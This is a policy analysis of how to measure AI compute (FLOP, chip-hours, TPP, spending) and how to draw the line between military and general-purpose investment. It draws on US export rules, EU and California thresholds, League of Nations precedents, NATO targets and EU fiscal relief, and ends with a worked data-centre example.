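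Chan and colleagues think the spending share would be easy to produce, because companies already track research costs for their budgets and taxes. They add that standardised tax definitions of research could make companies easier to compare. This would work best for companies under the same tax authority. The OECD says countries that give tax relief for research often use their own detailed spending categories, so tax figures from Anthropic and Z.ai might not cover the same costs. Tax records can also arrive later than ordinary research surveys, because inspectors have to finish checking the claims first, but this gives an official outside the company a chance to challenge the figures.

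## Counting computing power

A company's accounts record what it paid for compute, but not how much computing it got. Two developers with the same bill may have done very different amounts of computing, because one paid a lower price or kept its chips busier. A reporting rule therefore needs at least one physical unit alongside the amount spent, though every available unit leaves something out.

### One training run in five units

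The size of a training run in FLOP depends on four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × seconds × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve over the whole run. It is always below 100 per cent because chips wait for data from memory or from one another, and engineers stop runs to fix faults.

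Suppose the ministry's rented quarter of a data centre holds 10,000 chips and the ministry uses all of them to train one model. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), close to that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 35 per cent utilisation. Multiplying these four numbers gives about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The run takes 10,000 chips times 2,400 hours, which is 24 million chip-hours. At 2 dollars per chip-hour the ministry pays 48 million dollars, and at 3 dollars it pays 72 million.

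The power figure in the table assumes that each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts.

| Unit | The example run | What it measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 3 × 10^25 | Arithmetic done | Cost, idle time and the precision of the arithmetic |
| Chip-hours | 24 million | Time in use or reserved | How fast the chips are and how busy they were |
| H100 equivalents | About 10,000 | Capacity, adjusted for peak speed | Memory, connections between chips, and time in use |
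| Megawatts | 14 | Size of the site | The generation of chip and whether it is running |
| Money | 48 to 72 million dollars | What the customer paid | Price per hour, speed and utilisation |

FLOP is the closest measure of the work done, but engineers can raise the count by using less precise numbers. According to the figures that Denain and Wu used, the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections, has a peak speed of about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1.51 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. At equal utilisation, a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would report about 50% more FLOP for the same chips and hours.

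Chip-hours are easier to compare with a rental invoice, but an hour on a new chip provides more computing than an hour on an old one. Analysts therefore convert chips into equivalents of one model. The US government uses a related unit, total processing performance (TPP). *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), in the National Law Review, defines TPP as twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, times the number of bits in each number. Chips run faster at lower precision, and multiplying by the number of bits offsets much of that gain. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and Nvidia's newer B300 about 54,000, so 1,000 B300s count as roughly 3,400 H100s.

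These conversions rely on peak speed, which can mislead. The H800 counts as one H100 because the two chips have the same peak speed, but Denain and Wu assumed lower utilisation for the H800 because its memory and connections are weaker.

### Why money is not enough

Denain and Wu rearranged the formula to convert FLOP into dollars, dividing by peak speed and utilisation to get chip-hours and then multiplying by the hourly price. They assumed prices of 1.50 to 3.00 dollars per chip-hour and, for the main phase of training, utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent. Utilisation is lower still in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks, because the model must be run many times to produce the attempts.

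Those ranges give very different costs for the ministry's run. At 35 per cent utilisation and 1.50 dollars an hour, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about 36 million dollars. At 15 per cent, the same run takes 56 million chip-hours, which cost 168 million dollars at the higher price. Conversely, a budget of 48 million dollars could pay for anything from about 0.9 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's threshold for its strictest rules on AI models, 10^25 FLOP, lies inside that range, so an official who knew only the spending could not tell whether a model was above or below it.

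A price index can correct for changes in the price of a chip-hour, but not for utilisation or a switch to faster chips. If the ministry's bill stays at 48 million dollars while its provider installs chips twice as fast at the same hourly price, its computing power doubles but its reported spending does not change. A workable form would collect spending, chip-hours and chip type together, so that readers could calculate the price per chip-hour and the most FLOP the chips could have performed.

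### Capacity, use and rent

Chip counts and megawatts measure a stock, the capacity that exists on a given date. Chip-hours, FLOP and megawatt-hours measure a flow, the use of that capacity over a period. Spending can go toward either, because a purchase adds to the stock and rent pays for the flow.

Mixing purchases and rentals can lead a report to count a chip twice or miss it altogether. For example, if a cloud company buys 40,000 chips and rents 10,000 of them to an army for a year, adding the company's purchases to the army's rentals counts those 10,000 chips twice.

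| Rule | Cloud company reports | Army reports | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports chips they own or use | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000, although only 40,000 exist |
| The army reports chips it owns | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The army reports chips it owns or rents | Nothing | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Counting money has the same problem. If the chips cost 30,000 dollars each, the company spends 1.2 billion dollars on them. At 2 dollars an hour, the army pays 175 million dollars in rent. Adding the two overstates what the chips cost, because the company recovers the purchase price through the rent.

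Counting chips on a single date can also mislead. If the army's lease ended on 30 December, a count on the last day of the year would show no military use, although the army had used 10,000 chips for twelve months. A rule can avoid these errors by having owners report their stock and users report their chip-hours, in separate tables that nobody adds together. The owner's table should also show how much capacity each large customer rented, so that readers can compare it with what the customer reported.

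### The American rule on rented chips

US export controls ran into the rental problem on a large scale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. But according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies could therefore rent time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore, and trade statistics would show those chips as Malaysian or Singaporean imports.

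BIS (2026) said the November 2026 rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre outside the United States that provides more than 12 million TPP of capacity to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under a US arms embargo.

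The threshold equals 758 H100s or 223 B300s. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, 758 H100s need about 1 megawatt. BIS guidance from May 2025 had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, a cutoff that would have left out many sites the new threshold covers.

The rule addresses several ways of keeping capacity out of the count. It adds together the capacity of sites that share workloads. It also applies if a data centre starts serving restricted customers after the chips arrive, so it covers the use of the chips as well as their sale. Data centres that already provided this much capacity to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence.

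BIS also said that a 2023 control already covered chips for a data centre whose main remote user is a restricted company. The law firm Holland & Knight quotes the test as "greater than 50 percent of total compute" in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

The absolute and relative tests catch different cases. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s in a 40,000-chip data centre uses 25 per cent of it, less than half, but has 158 million TPP, about 13 times the threshold of 12 million. If it rents 600 H100s in a centre of 1,000, it stays under the threshold but uses 60 per cent of the capacity. A reporting rule for military compute could also use both tests, so that it covers large tenants of big sites as well as any tenant that uses most of a small one.

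The rule still measures capacity, not use. A customer that rented 750 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 and ran them for a year at 35 per cent utilisation would perform about 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Renting the same chips for a week would yield about a fiftieth of that, but the TPP would be the same. A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at every one, provided that the sites did not share workloads. The rule does not cover chips in American data centres, because they have not been exported. It also does not cover capacity that serves only commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the provider files a report.

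### What a count of training runs misses

Many proposals for reporting compute start with the training run because it has a beginning, an end and a named product. But Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, or about 500 million dollars out of 5 billion. The share was 12.3 per cent of 216 million dollars at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent of 141 million at MiniMax, each over a twelve-month period.

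Denain and Wu matched each twelve months of the two Chinese companies' reported research spending with models released a quarter later, because developers pay for a model's computing months before its release. They then estimated each model's FLOP and converted it to money.

The method involves a lot of judgement. Leaving out MiniMax's Hailuo video models, one of which had an especially uncertain training cost, lowers the company's final-run share from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. Z.ai's research figure covers computing services it bought but not hardware it owns, so its total is probably too low and its final-run share of 12.3 per cent too high. Final runs stay well under half of the total in every version, so neither correction changes the main finding.

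These are also shares of money, and the shares of FLOP would differ. Chips sit idle more during research, between experiments or after failed jobs, while engineers try to keep them busy throughout a final run. Suppose a developer spends 10 per cent of its money on final runs at 35 per cent utilisation and the rest on experiments at 15 per cent. If the chips and their prices were the same, the final runs would account for about 21 per cent of the FLOP. Experiments would therefore have a smaller share in a report in FLOP than in a report in dollars, for the same use of chips.

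A rule that covered only final training runs would also miss unreleased models. Denain and Wu left out models that the companies trained and supplied directly to customers without a public release, but doubted that this affected their commercial estimates much. The omission would matter more in a military report, since a company that trained a model for one defence ministry would have little reason to release it.

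A rule confined to training runs would also miss the computing power used to run finished models. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent 2.7 billion dollars on inference in 2025, about two-thirds as much as it spent on research compute. Over shorter periods that year, inference spending was about 27 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 5 per cent at Z.ai. A ministry that only used a commercial model to analyse drone images would report zero under such a rule, however many chips it used.

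### The thresholds in Europe and California

Existing law mostly uses compute to decide which models need closer supervision, not to track spending. The European Commission presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or 15 million euros, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

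Developers can estimate the total in two ways. The hardware method uses the formula above. The architecture method, which suits large language models, multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of training tokens (fragments of text), and then by six. The factor of six reflects about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the model. A model with 250 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the ministry's run.

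An auditor could use one method to check the other. If the ministry's chip records gave 3 × 10^25 FLOP but the model's size and data gave only 10^25, the auditor could ask what else the chips had been used for. The check is harder for models with complex designs. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, lists their compute as difficult to estimate.

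The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent, partly because developers may have to make their estimate before training ends. A developer that honestly reported 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP could have used slightly more than 10^25. The Commission's worked examples assume 50 per cent utilisation, well above the range that Denain and Wu assumed for H800s. For a given number of chip-hours, assuming 50 per cent utilisation instead of 25 doubles the estimate, so a form should require developers to state their utilisation and how they measured it.

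California's threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because both kinds count, a developer can't avoid the threshold by training with integers. The total includes operations used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes.

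An earlier California bill also included a cost threshold. Its first definition covered a model if it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than 100 million dollars at average cloud prices, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. On chips like the ministry's, 10^26 operations take about 79 million chip-hours, which cost about 159 million dollars at 2 dollars an hour but about 99 million at 1.25 dollars. If rental prices had fallen that far, the bill would no longer have covered the same model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The version that became law has no cost threshold for models, though some of its duties apply only to companies with revenue above 500 million dollars.

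### What goes into the total

*Measuring Training Compute* sets out the method favoured by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. Like the Commission, the Forum counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and accepts both ways of calculating. It allows approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent. Its method differs from the two legal texts in what it counts.

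| Type of compute | European Commission, 10^25 threshold | California | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, by the same developer | Report only the best variant in each period |
| Synthetic data | Yes, unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and discarded versions | No | Not mentioned | No |
| Training the parent model for distillation | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
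| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | Not mentioned | No |

Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. Under the Commission's approach, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computing used to generate all 100. If the data is public, the developer can leave out this computing, because the data may be impossible to distinguish from other public material. Distillation uses the outputs of one model, often a large one, to train another. The Commission counts the computing used to generate private data for the new model, but not the computing used to train the first model.

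The effect of these choices shows up in a hypothetical developer's account for one model.

| Step | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 8 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 |
| Private synthetic data written by a larger parent model | 1.5 |
| Abandoned earlier version | 6 |
| Training the parent model | 50 |

The Commission's method counts only the first three steps, which total 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold. All five steps total 6.65 × 10^25. If the developer published the synthetic data, the Commission's total would fall to 0.9 × 10^25, and the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply to the same model.

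The Commission and the Forum have a reasonable case for the exclusions, because both use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. Researchers learn something from an abandoned version, but none of its computing ends up in the released model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues instead that leaving out discarded versions and repeated calculations lets developers game the count by omitting substantial work. It also favours counting the parent models used in distillation, which the Commission included in its draft guidelines but dropped from the final text.

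Counting a parent model's training compute is difficult when another company owns the model. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to train its own, according to Denain and Wu. MiniMax would not know how much compute had gone into Claude. If five companies distilled the same parent, adding its training compute to each new model's total would count it five times.

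These disputes mostly disappear when the purpose is to report annual compute. A chip costs as much and is just as unavailable for other work whether it runs a failed experiment or a successful training run. A chip-hour total includes failed runs, repeated calculations and evaluations without any special rule. It also counts the parent model once, in its developer's report for the year it was trained. The drafter would only have to decide which chips and users to include.

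The legal methods also count computing power by model rather than by year. A developer that trained ten models with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP each would have used 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but no model would have crossed the European threshold. A training run that began in October and ended in March would count toward one model but fall in two reporting years.

The limits of a compute threshold are clearest when a model is fine-tuned for military use. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that the European rules normally treat a company that modifies another's general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the ministry's model, that is 10^25 FLOP. A defence contractor might adapt the same model to recognise targets with 10^23 FLOP, which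 would take about 79,000 chip-hours and cost about 160,000 dollars at 2 dollars an hour. The adaptation could matter more to an opposing army than the original training, but only a record of what the job was for would show it, not a FLOP threshold or a spending total.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the state's definitions. It must consider whether people outside a company can verify that a model is covered. Chip-hours are easier for outsiders to verify than FLOP because invoices for rented chips record the hours, while often only the engineers who ran the job know the utilisation needed to estimate FLOP.

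## General-purpose investment that adds to war potential

An invoice for chip-hours records the computing that an army used, but in a war the army could take over the rest of the data centre. A reporting rule therefore has to address general-purpose investment, meaning spending on things with wide civilian use that could also help a state to fight. Long before data centres existed, governments argued about how railways, ports and schools added to war potential.

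### The argument from war potential

When the League of Nations Technical Committee settled its definition in 1933, it rejected the argument that anything a country draws on in war should count. That argument would cover schools, which prepare future soldiers, and sound public finances, which let a government pay for a long war. The committee even mentioned spending that taught citizens respect for "order and discipline".

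If a treaty counted all investment that adds to war potential as military spending, it would cover nearly the whole state budget. A government that doubled its spending on school construction would appear to be arming as fast as one that spent the same additional amount on bombers.

The committee objected that nobody could measure this military value accurately. Suppose a state spends 100 million on a railway that carries grain in peacetime and would carry troops in a war. To report the military share, an official would have to guess how many troop trains would run in a future war and how much longer the same troops would take by road. One honest official could arrive at 5 million and another at 50 million, and neither could prove the other wrong. The objection is therefore weaker wherever someone can measure the military use of a civilian asset.

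In *The War Potential of Nations* (1956), the Princeton political economist Klaus Knorr traced a country's war potential to its economic capacity, its administrative competence and its people's motivation to fight. So two states with identical steel industries could have very different war potential if only one had officials who could redirect the steel within weeks. Budgets have no line for motivation, and administrative skill appears in them only as ordinary salaries. Adding up investment in factories and railways would therefore measure, at best, the economic part of war potential.

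### Where the League drew the line

The committee went through the doubtful cases one at a time.

| Case | Counted as military | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Railways and roads | A frontier line built only to move troops and not in regular ordinary use | Other lines, however useful to an army |
| Civil aviation | Nothing, provisionally | Airports, airlines and other civil flying |
| Merchant ships | Strengthening decks, and keeping ships available to the state for war use | Ordinary spending on commercial shipping |
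| Private firms | State shares and subsidies in firms that made war material in peacetime | Stakes in other firms |
| Industrial mobilisation | Subsidies that let a civilian factory switch to war material at once | General support for industry |
| Weather, mapping and coastal services | The share of the work done for the armed forces | The rest |
| Education | Military training in schools | Public education |

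The exclusion of civil aviation was provisional because another body at the Conference was still deciding whether to regulate it. Britain, France and Italy each ran military and civil flying from a single air ministry, so officials there had to separate the two before they could report either.

The railway rule was the strictest. A line counted only if it had a purely strategic purpose and carried no regular ordinary traffic, so a government could have excluded a troop railway from its total by running a daily passenger train on it. Under buildings, the committee's list had looser wording, which covered the construction or modification of roads, bridges and railways "for specifically military purposes". On that wording, the cost of reinforcing a bridge to carry guns would count even if civilians kept using it.

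The rule on merchant ships worked in the same way. A passenger liner is a civilian ship, but its owner has no commercial reason to pay for a deck strong enough to hold a gun, so only the extra steel was military. An added-cost test like this one does not require guesses about future wars, because a shipbuilder can price the steel.

Subsidies to arms firms were harder to define because they took many forms. A state could buy shares, make a loan, hand over property or grant a privilege, either directly or through a bank. The earlier budget experts had feared that such subsidies might grow if the treaty ignored them. The Technical Committee agreed and counted subsidies in any form, but only those to firms that made war material for the forces in peacetime.

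The committee also counted preparation for industrial mobilisation, the switch of factories to war production. If a state paid a tractor maker 2 million to store steel and install tools so that it could produce shells as soon as a war began, all 2 million counted. If the state paid the same firm 10 million to expand its factory and make cheaper tractors, none of it counted, even though the larger factory would also produce more shells in a war.

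States had to document the military share of mixed services such as mapping, but the committee accepted that some shares were not worth calculating. The Swedish delegation had collected the accounts of rifle clubs, the Red Cross, motoring associations and similar bodies, with more than 100,000 members in total. After considerable work, it found that they had spent 277,465 crowns on defence, equal to 0.2 per cent of Swedish defence spending. The committee left such sums out unless an association gave money or equipment to the forces. A rule for AI could ignore a ministry's few chatbot subscriptions for the same reason.

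The committee used a different test in each of these decisions. It considered purpose for a railway, added cost for a ship's deck, and the customer for a weather forecast. The three tests would give different answers for a data centre.

### NATO's second category

NATO members broadened what they count at their 2025 summit in The Hague, when they added a looser category of 1.5 per cent of national income to their 3.5 per cent target for core defence. NATO (2026) describes the 1.5 per cent as broader investment, for example to protect critical infrastructure, defend networks, prepare civilians for a crisis, innovate and strengthen the defence industry. Much of what the League committee had left out as impossible to measure could now count toward the 1.5 per cent. Spain obtained an exemption from the target, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara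 Summit?* (2026).

Kington (2025), in *Italy disavows plan to count massive Sicily bridge as NATO spending*, reported that Italian officials had considered counting a planned 13.5 billion euro bridge from the mainland to Sicily under the 1.5 per cent category. The transport minister called the bridge "evidently dual use" because it would ease access to bases on the island. The category comes to about 30 billion euros a year for Italy, and the investment bank Equita estimated that the bridge would cost around 4 billion euros a year at the peak of construction, about an eighth of that. The American ambassador to NATO objected to counting bridges without strategic military value, and the transport ministry replied that using NATO resources was not on its agenda.

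The ambassador's objection was political, since Italy would not have broken any written rule. The Atlantic Council's *NATO's spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting* (2025) notes that the summit declaration contained no definitions, list of eligible items or reporting standards for the 1.5 per cent. Brookings' *Europe's difficult trade-off between military and welfare spending* adds that states with weak finances have the most reason to present already planned projects as military.

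Two proposals for closing the gap differ on railways. The Atlantic Council article proposes a ban on relabelling, under which a government could count the cost of reinforcing civilian infrastructure for heavy armour but not the whole cost of a new high-speed line. This is close to the League's rule on ships' decks. The Heritage Foundation's *NATO's 1.5 Percent Infrastructure Target* (Beaver and Embree, 2026) would count whatever credibly improves NATO operations. Its model project is Rail Baltica, a new railway joining the three Baltic states to Poland, which would let troops reach the eastern frontier faster. Under the ban on relabelling, only the extra cost of making that line fit for tanks would qualify.

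Beaver and Embree also warn against creative accounting, yet they would accept physical barriers on borders that face mass migration. A test of usefulness depends on what the person applying it considers a threat. An engineer can estimate added cost without making that judgment. But a test of added cost would put Rail Baltica's military cost at zero if the line needed no strengthening, however many tanks it could carry.

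The 1.5 per cent also overlaps with core defence. In an essay on the new target, SIPRI researchers note that spending on the arms industry and defence infrastructure would typically already count as core defence. An ammunition plant might therefore fit either category, and a careless government could count it in both. According to The Record, the budgets of military cyber commands and the protection of operational military networks would probably fall under the 3.5 per cent. That would leave the protection of civilian networks for the 1.5 per cent.

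In July 2026 NATO (2026) expected five members to meet the 3.5 per cent guideline that year and 17 to meet the 1.5 per cent guideline. The deadline was still nine years away, so the second figure suggests that much of the money was for things members were already buying. Readers cannot easily check this, because NATO's official spending figures omit progress on the 1.5 per cent, according to ICDS (2026), an Estonian research centre. Estonia's prime minister nevertheless told the July summit that the country already invested almost 7 per cent.

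In September the alliance published its list of resilience requirements, which NATO's *Prepare, protect, prevail* (2026) links to the 1.5 per cent. The requirements date from 2016 and cover areas such as secure energy, communications, food and water. They make the goal clearer, but a requirement to maintain the electricity supply in a crisis does not settle whether a new power station counts as security spending.

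### The European dispute over fiscal relief

EU rules limit how fast members' public spending may grow. The European Commission's *Accommodating increased defence expenditure within the Stability and Growth Pact* (2025) proposed that a state could exceed its limit by up to 1.5 per cent of national income a year for four years, provided that the excess came from higher defence spending. Within that margin, a government could borrow for any item that counted as defence without breaking the rules.

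Ministers first argued over how to define defence spending. *EU Commission clarifies what is meant by "defence spending"* (Bonini, 2025) reported that the Netherlands in particular wanted a definition. European Interest's *EU scrambles to redefine what constitutes defence spending* reported that existing practice classed Poland's new $1.3 billion ammunition factory as construction rather than defence. Italy wanted to include the cost of dealing with migrants from North Africa, and Spain wanted to include climate projects. EU officials said they would support neither, and that cyber security would not qualify unless the military had bought the computers.

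The European Commission chose an existing statistical category, the defence division of the international classification of government functions (COFOG). It covers military and civil defence, foreign military aid and defence research. The Commission called it close to NATO's definition but listed some differences. For example, NATO does not follow the national-accounts rule that records a weapon when the army takes delivery. Poland's finance minister said governments did not want to "manipulate definitions", according to Agence Europe's *EU countries agree on broad definition of military expenditure*.

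The boundary lasted a little over a year. After war in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies, Italy's prime minister asked for more room to spend. In June 2026 the Commission offered to let states use part of the defence allowance for energy security. Agence Europe's *European Commission to grant greater fiscal flexibility to certain EU countries* listed public aid for electric cars, batteries and solar panels among the eligible spending. A state that already used its full allowance could cut defence spending to make room for energy measures.

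Italy became the 19th member to seek the relief when it applied in September, and the Commission backed its request in October, according to Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026). Finance ministers then approved it. Adnkronos' *Ue, ok Ecofin a flessibilità Italia per la difesa e l'energia* reported that Italy's first list of measures included more efficient buildings, rail and public transport, and biofuels, though the Commission still had to assess each of them.

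Solar panels thus entered an allowance that officials had closed to Spain's climate projects in 2025, although the Commission had not reclassified them as defence. Energy spending has its own ceiling of 0.3 per cent of national income a year, and 0.6 per cent in total for 2026 to 2028, within the overall 1.5 per cent. Only measures that governments decided on after 28 February 2026 qualify, and Italy has to report on them twice a year, so readers can see how much of the relief went to defence and how much to energy. NATO's 1.5 per cent covers a similar mix of spending without these controls.

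### Data centres, models and chip plants

AI sharpens the old question because armies now depend on products that companies built for everyone. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) describes AI products ranging from mostly civilian to mostly military. Commercial cloud services are at the civilian end, but they also support armies' AI systems.

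The largest American technology companies invested more than 300 billion dollars in data centres, computing and other infrastructure in 2025. Counting all of it as military because the Pentagon might one day need it would add about 30 per cent to a trillion-dollar defence budget. Reported military spending would then rise and fall mainly with companies' hopes of selling AI to businesses. The League's reasoning would exclude the cost of building data centres but include any rent an army pays to use them.

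General AI models, like schools, serve both civilian and military purposes. A language model that helps accountants also helps intelligence analysts, and Bego notes that armies increasingly adapt commercial models for analysis, command and targeting. A narrow total of military AI spending would exclude the developer's training costs but include the army's subscription and the cost of adapting the model.

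State ownership complicates reporting. Suppose a government buys 5 billion dollars of shares in a developer that earns 2 per cent of its revenue from armies. Reporting the whole stake would add 5 billion to the military total, while reporting it in proportion to revenue would add 100 million. The League committee's special list of subsidies covered firms with arms manufacture "among their objects", even if they mostly served civilians. Bego thinks governments could come under pressure to prop up the AI market for strategic reasons if investors lose confidence. Officials would then have to classify some very large rescues.

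Spending on a chip plant is easier to split, at least at first. If a state pays 2 billion toward a plant, including 200 million for a secure production line that makes chips only for weapons, that 200 million is military in the same way as the strengthened deck. The rest supports industry. But the League's rule on mobilisation assumed that a factory needed new tools before it could make arms, and that the state would pay for them. A plant that makes AI chips needs little conversion, since the same chip can go into a hospital's server or an army's. A government could therefore gain a large wartime supply without paying for anything an auditor would recognise as preparation.

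Even for a shipyard that builds warships, it can be unclear whether investment counts as defence spending. Australia's defence finance chief told a parliamentary hearing in October 2025 that the country's NATO-style spending figure included investment by the state-owned company that partly manages the Osborne naval shipyard. The 2026 defence strategy then excluded investment in the yard from its additional funding. The Strategist's *The three ways to count Australian defence spending* could not establish whether the NATO-style figure still included the company.

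The Pentagon's 2027 request raises the reverse problem because it puts general investment under a military heading. According to Edwards, the plan that includes the AI Arsenal would also create a National Security Investment Fund for energy systems, manufacturing capacity, communications networks and logistics infrastructure. Edwards gives no amount for the fund. A rule based on who pays would count the whole fund as military spending. A rule based on purpose would require checking each project, because a generator for an air base and a power line for a whole region could both count as "energy systems".

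The League's reconciliation table could handle such a fund, because the state would have to explain each civilian project it subtracted. If the fund makes loans or buys shares, as its name suggests it might, the rule would also have to cover money that comes back. Otherwise, a loan of 100 million that a battery maker repays after five years would permanently count as 100 million of military spending.

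### Five rules for one data centre

A hypothetical data centre shows how much the choice of rule matters. A private company spends 3 billion dollars a year on it, including its chips and buildings. The army rents 15 per cent of the capacity at cost, for 0.45 billion. This year the state also pays the company a subsidy of 1 billion, on condition that the company hands over 60 per cent of the capacity, including the army's 15 per cent, in a mobilisation. Other customers pay the remaining 1.55 billion.

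| Rule | Calculation | Military spending, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive military use: count the site only if nobody else uses it | Other customers use 85 per cent | 0 |
| Apportionment: count the military share of the cost | 15% × 3 | 0.45 |
| Apportionment plus subsidy | 0.45 + 1 | 1.45 |
| Reserved capacity: count the share promised for war | 60% × 3 | 1.8 |
| Full inclusion | All of it | 3 |

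The third rule counts exactly what the state paid. The reserved-capacity rule would add 0.35 billion of private customers' money to reported military spending, and full inclusion would add all 1.55 billion of it. The first rule leaves out 0.45 billion that the army spent.

Under the League's 1933 list, the total would probably have been 1.45 billion, since the list counted both rent and subsidies for industrial mobilisation. Under NATO's categories, the rent looks like core defence, and a government might well count the subsidy towards the 1.5 per cent. EU statisticians would have to decide whether the subsidy was defence or support for industry, much as they did with Poland's factory.

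A rule should also give sensible results when circumstances change. The table below repeats the calculation for two other cases. In the first, the following year, the subsidy has ended but the company's promise still stands. In the second, the company doubles the site for civilian customers while the army's use, the subsidy and the 60 per cent condition stay the same.

| Billions of dollars | Exclusive use | Apportionment | Apportionment plus subsidy | Reserved capacity | Full inclusion |
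|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Following year, no subsidy | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Site doubles for civilians | 0 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 3.6 | 6 |

In the following year, apportionment plus subsidy falls by 1 billion, although the army could still take over just as many chips. Only the reserved-capacity rule still counts that promise. When the site doubles in size, reported military spending under full inclusion rises by 3 billion because the company expanded to serve more shoppers and office workers. The reserved-capacity figure also doubles, but that increase is better justified because the state can now claim twice as many chips.

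Governments could manipulate each of these rules. If the army rented the entire site, the exclusive-use rule would give 3 billion, but leasing 1 per cent of the site to a university would bring the figure back to 0. If a government replaced the subsidy with a tax break of the same value, the third rule would give 0.45 billion unless it also covered tax breaks. A government could also drop the written condition and rely on a general law that lets it requisition property in a war. Nothing would then count under the reserved-capacity rule unless the drafters treated the general law as a reservation, in which case every data centre in the country would count in full.

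Apportionment is the hardest of the five to manipulate outright, because both the army and its landlord have invoices for the rent. But a state could lower the figure by paying the landlord a low rent and making up the difference with the subsidy, so apportionment works better with the subsidy included.

### Narrow or broad

The best argument for a narrow boundary is that readers can check the total. Rent and subsidies leave records, and two auditors with the same records should reach about the same figure. A narrow total also makes changes easier to see. A 5 billion dollar rise in a government's drone spending stands out in a military AI total of 20 billion, but an ordinary change in the market could hide it if the total also included 300 billion of private data centres. Under a treaty with a spending ceiling, a broad boundary would also penalise economic development, since a country that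 built its first large data centres for banks and hospitals could exceed its limit without buying any weapons.

The strongest argument for a broad boundary is that computing power can be redirected quickly. A 1930s tractor factory took time to convert, but a cloud company can move a group of chips from advertising to image analysis without altering a building. A state near its ceiling could therefore keep its military budget small, encourage private companies to build computing capacity, and take over their chips in a crisis. Its reports would be accurate but give its neighbours no warning. The Atlantic Council's *Civilian infrastructure is now a strategic target* adds evidence from Ukraine, where Russia has repeatedly struck power stations, railways, ports and communications because the country's defence depends on them.

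The League committee's objection also has less force for computing than for schools, because an inspector can count chips and add up their speed but cannot measure the military value of a recruit's literacy. The chip count shows only capacity, and military value also depends on whether the army has suitable models, secure connections and trained staff. Knorr's point about administrative competence applies here. An army with 10,000 chips and people who have practised using them may gain more than one that seizes 100,000 and spends the first months of the war trying to get access to them.

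Both arguments can hold because they concern different uses of the figure. The narrow boundary is better for a spending ceiling, which needs a total that a court or commission could enforce. A neighbouring state looking for warning signs also needs to know about the capacity that supports the army. A reporting form can serve both purposes by listing general investment on a separate line outside the total.

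For the hypothetical data centre, the state would report 1.45 billion dollars in its military total. The separate line would describe the site's physical size, such as its number of chips, and give the shares that the army rents and that the state may claim in a war. Leaving money out of that line would make it harder to add to the total. When both categories are percentages of national income, as with NATO's two targets, politicians add them together, as they did to reach Estonia's 7 per cent.

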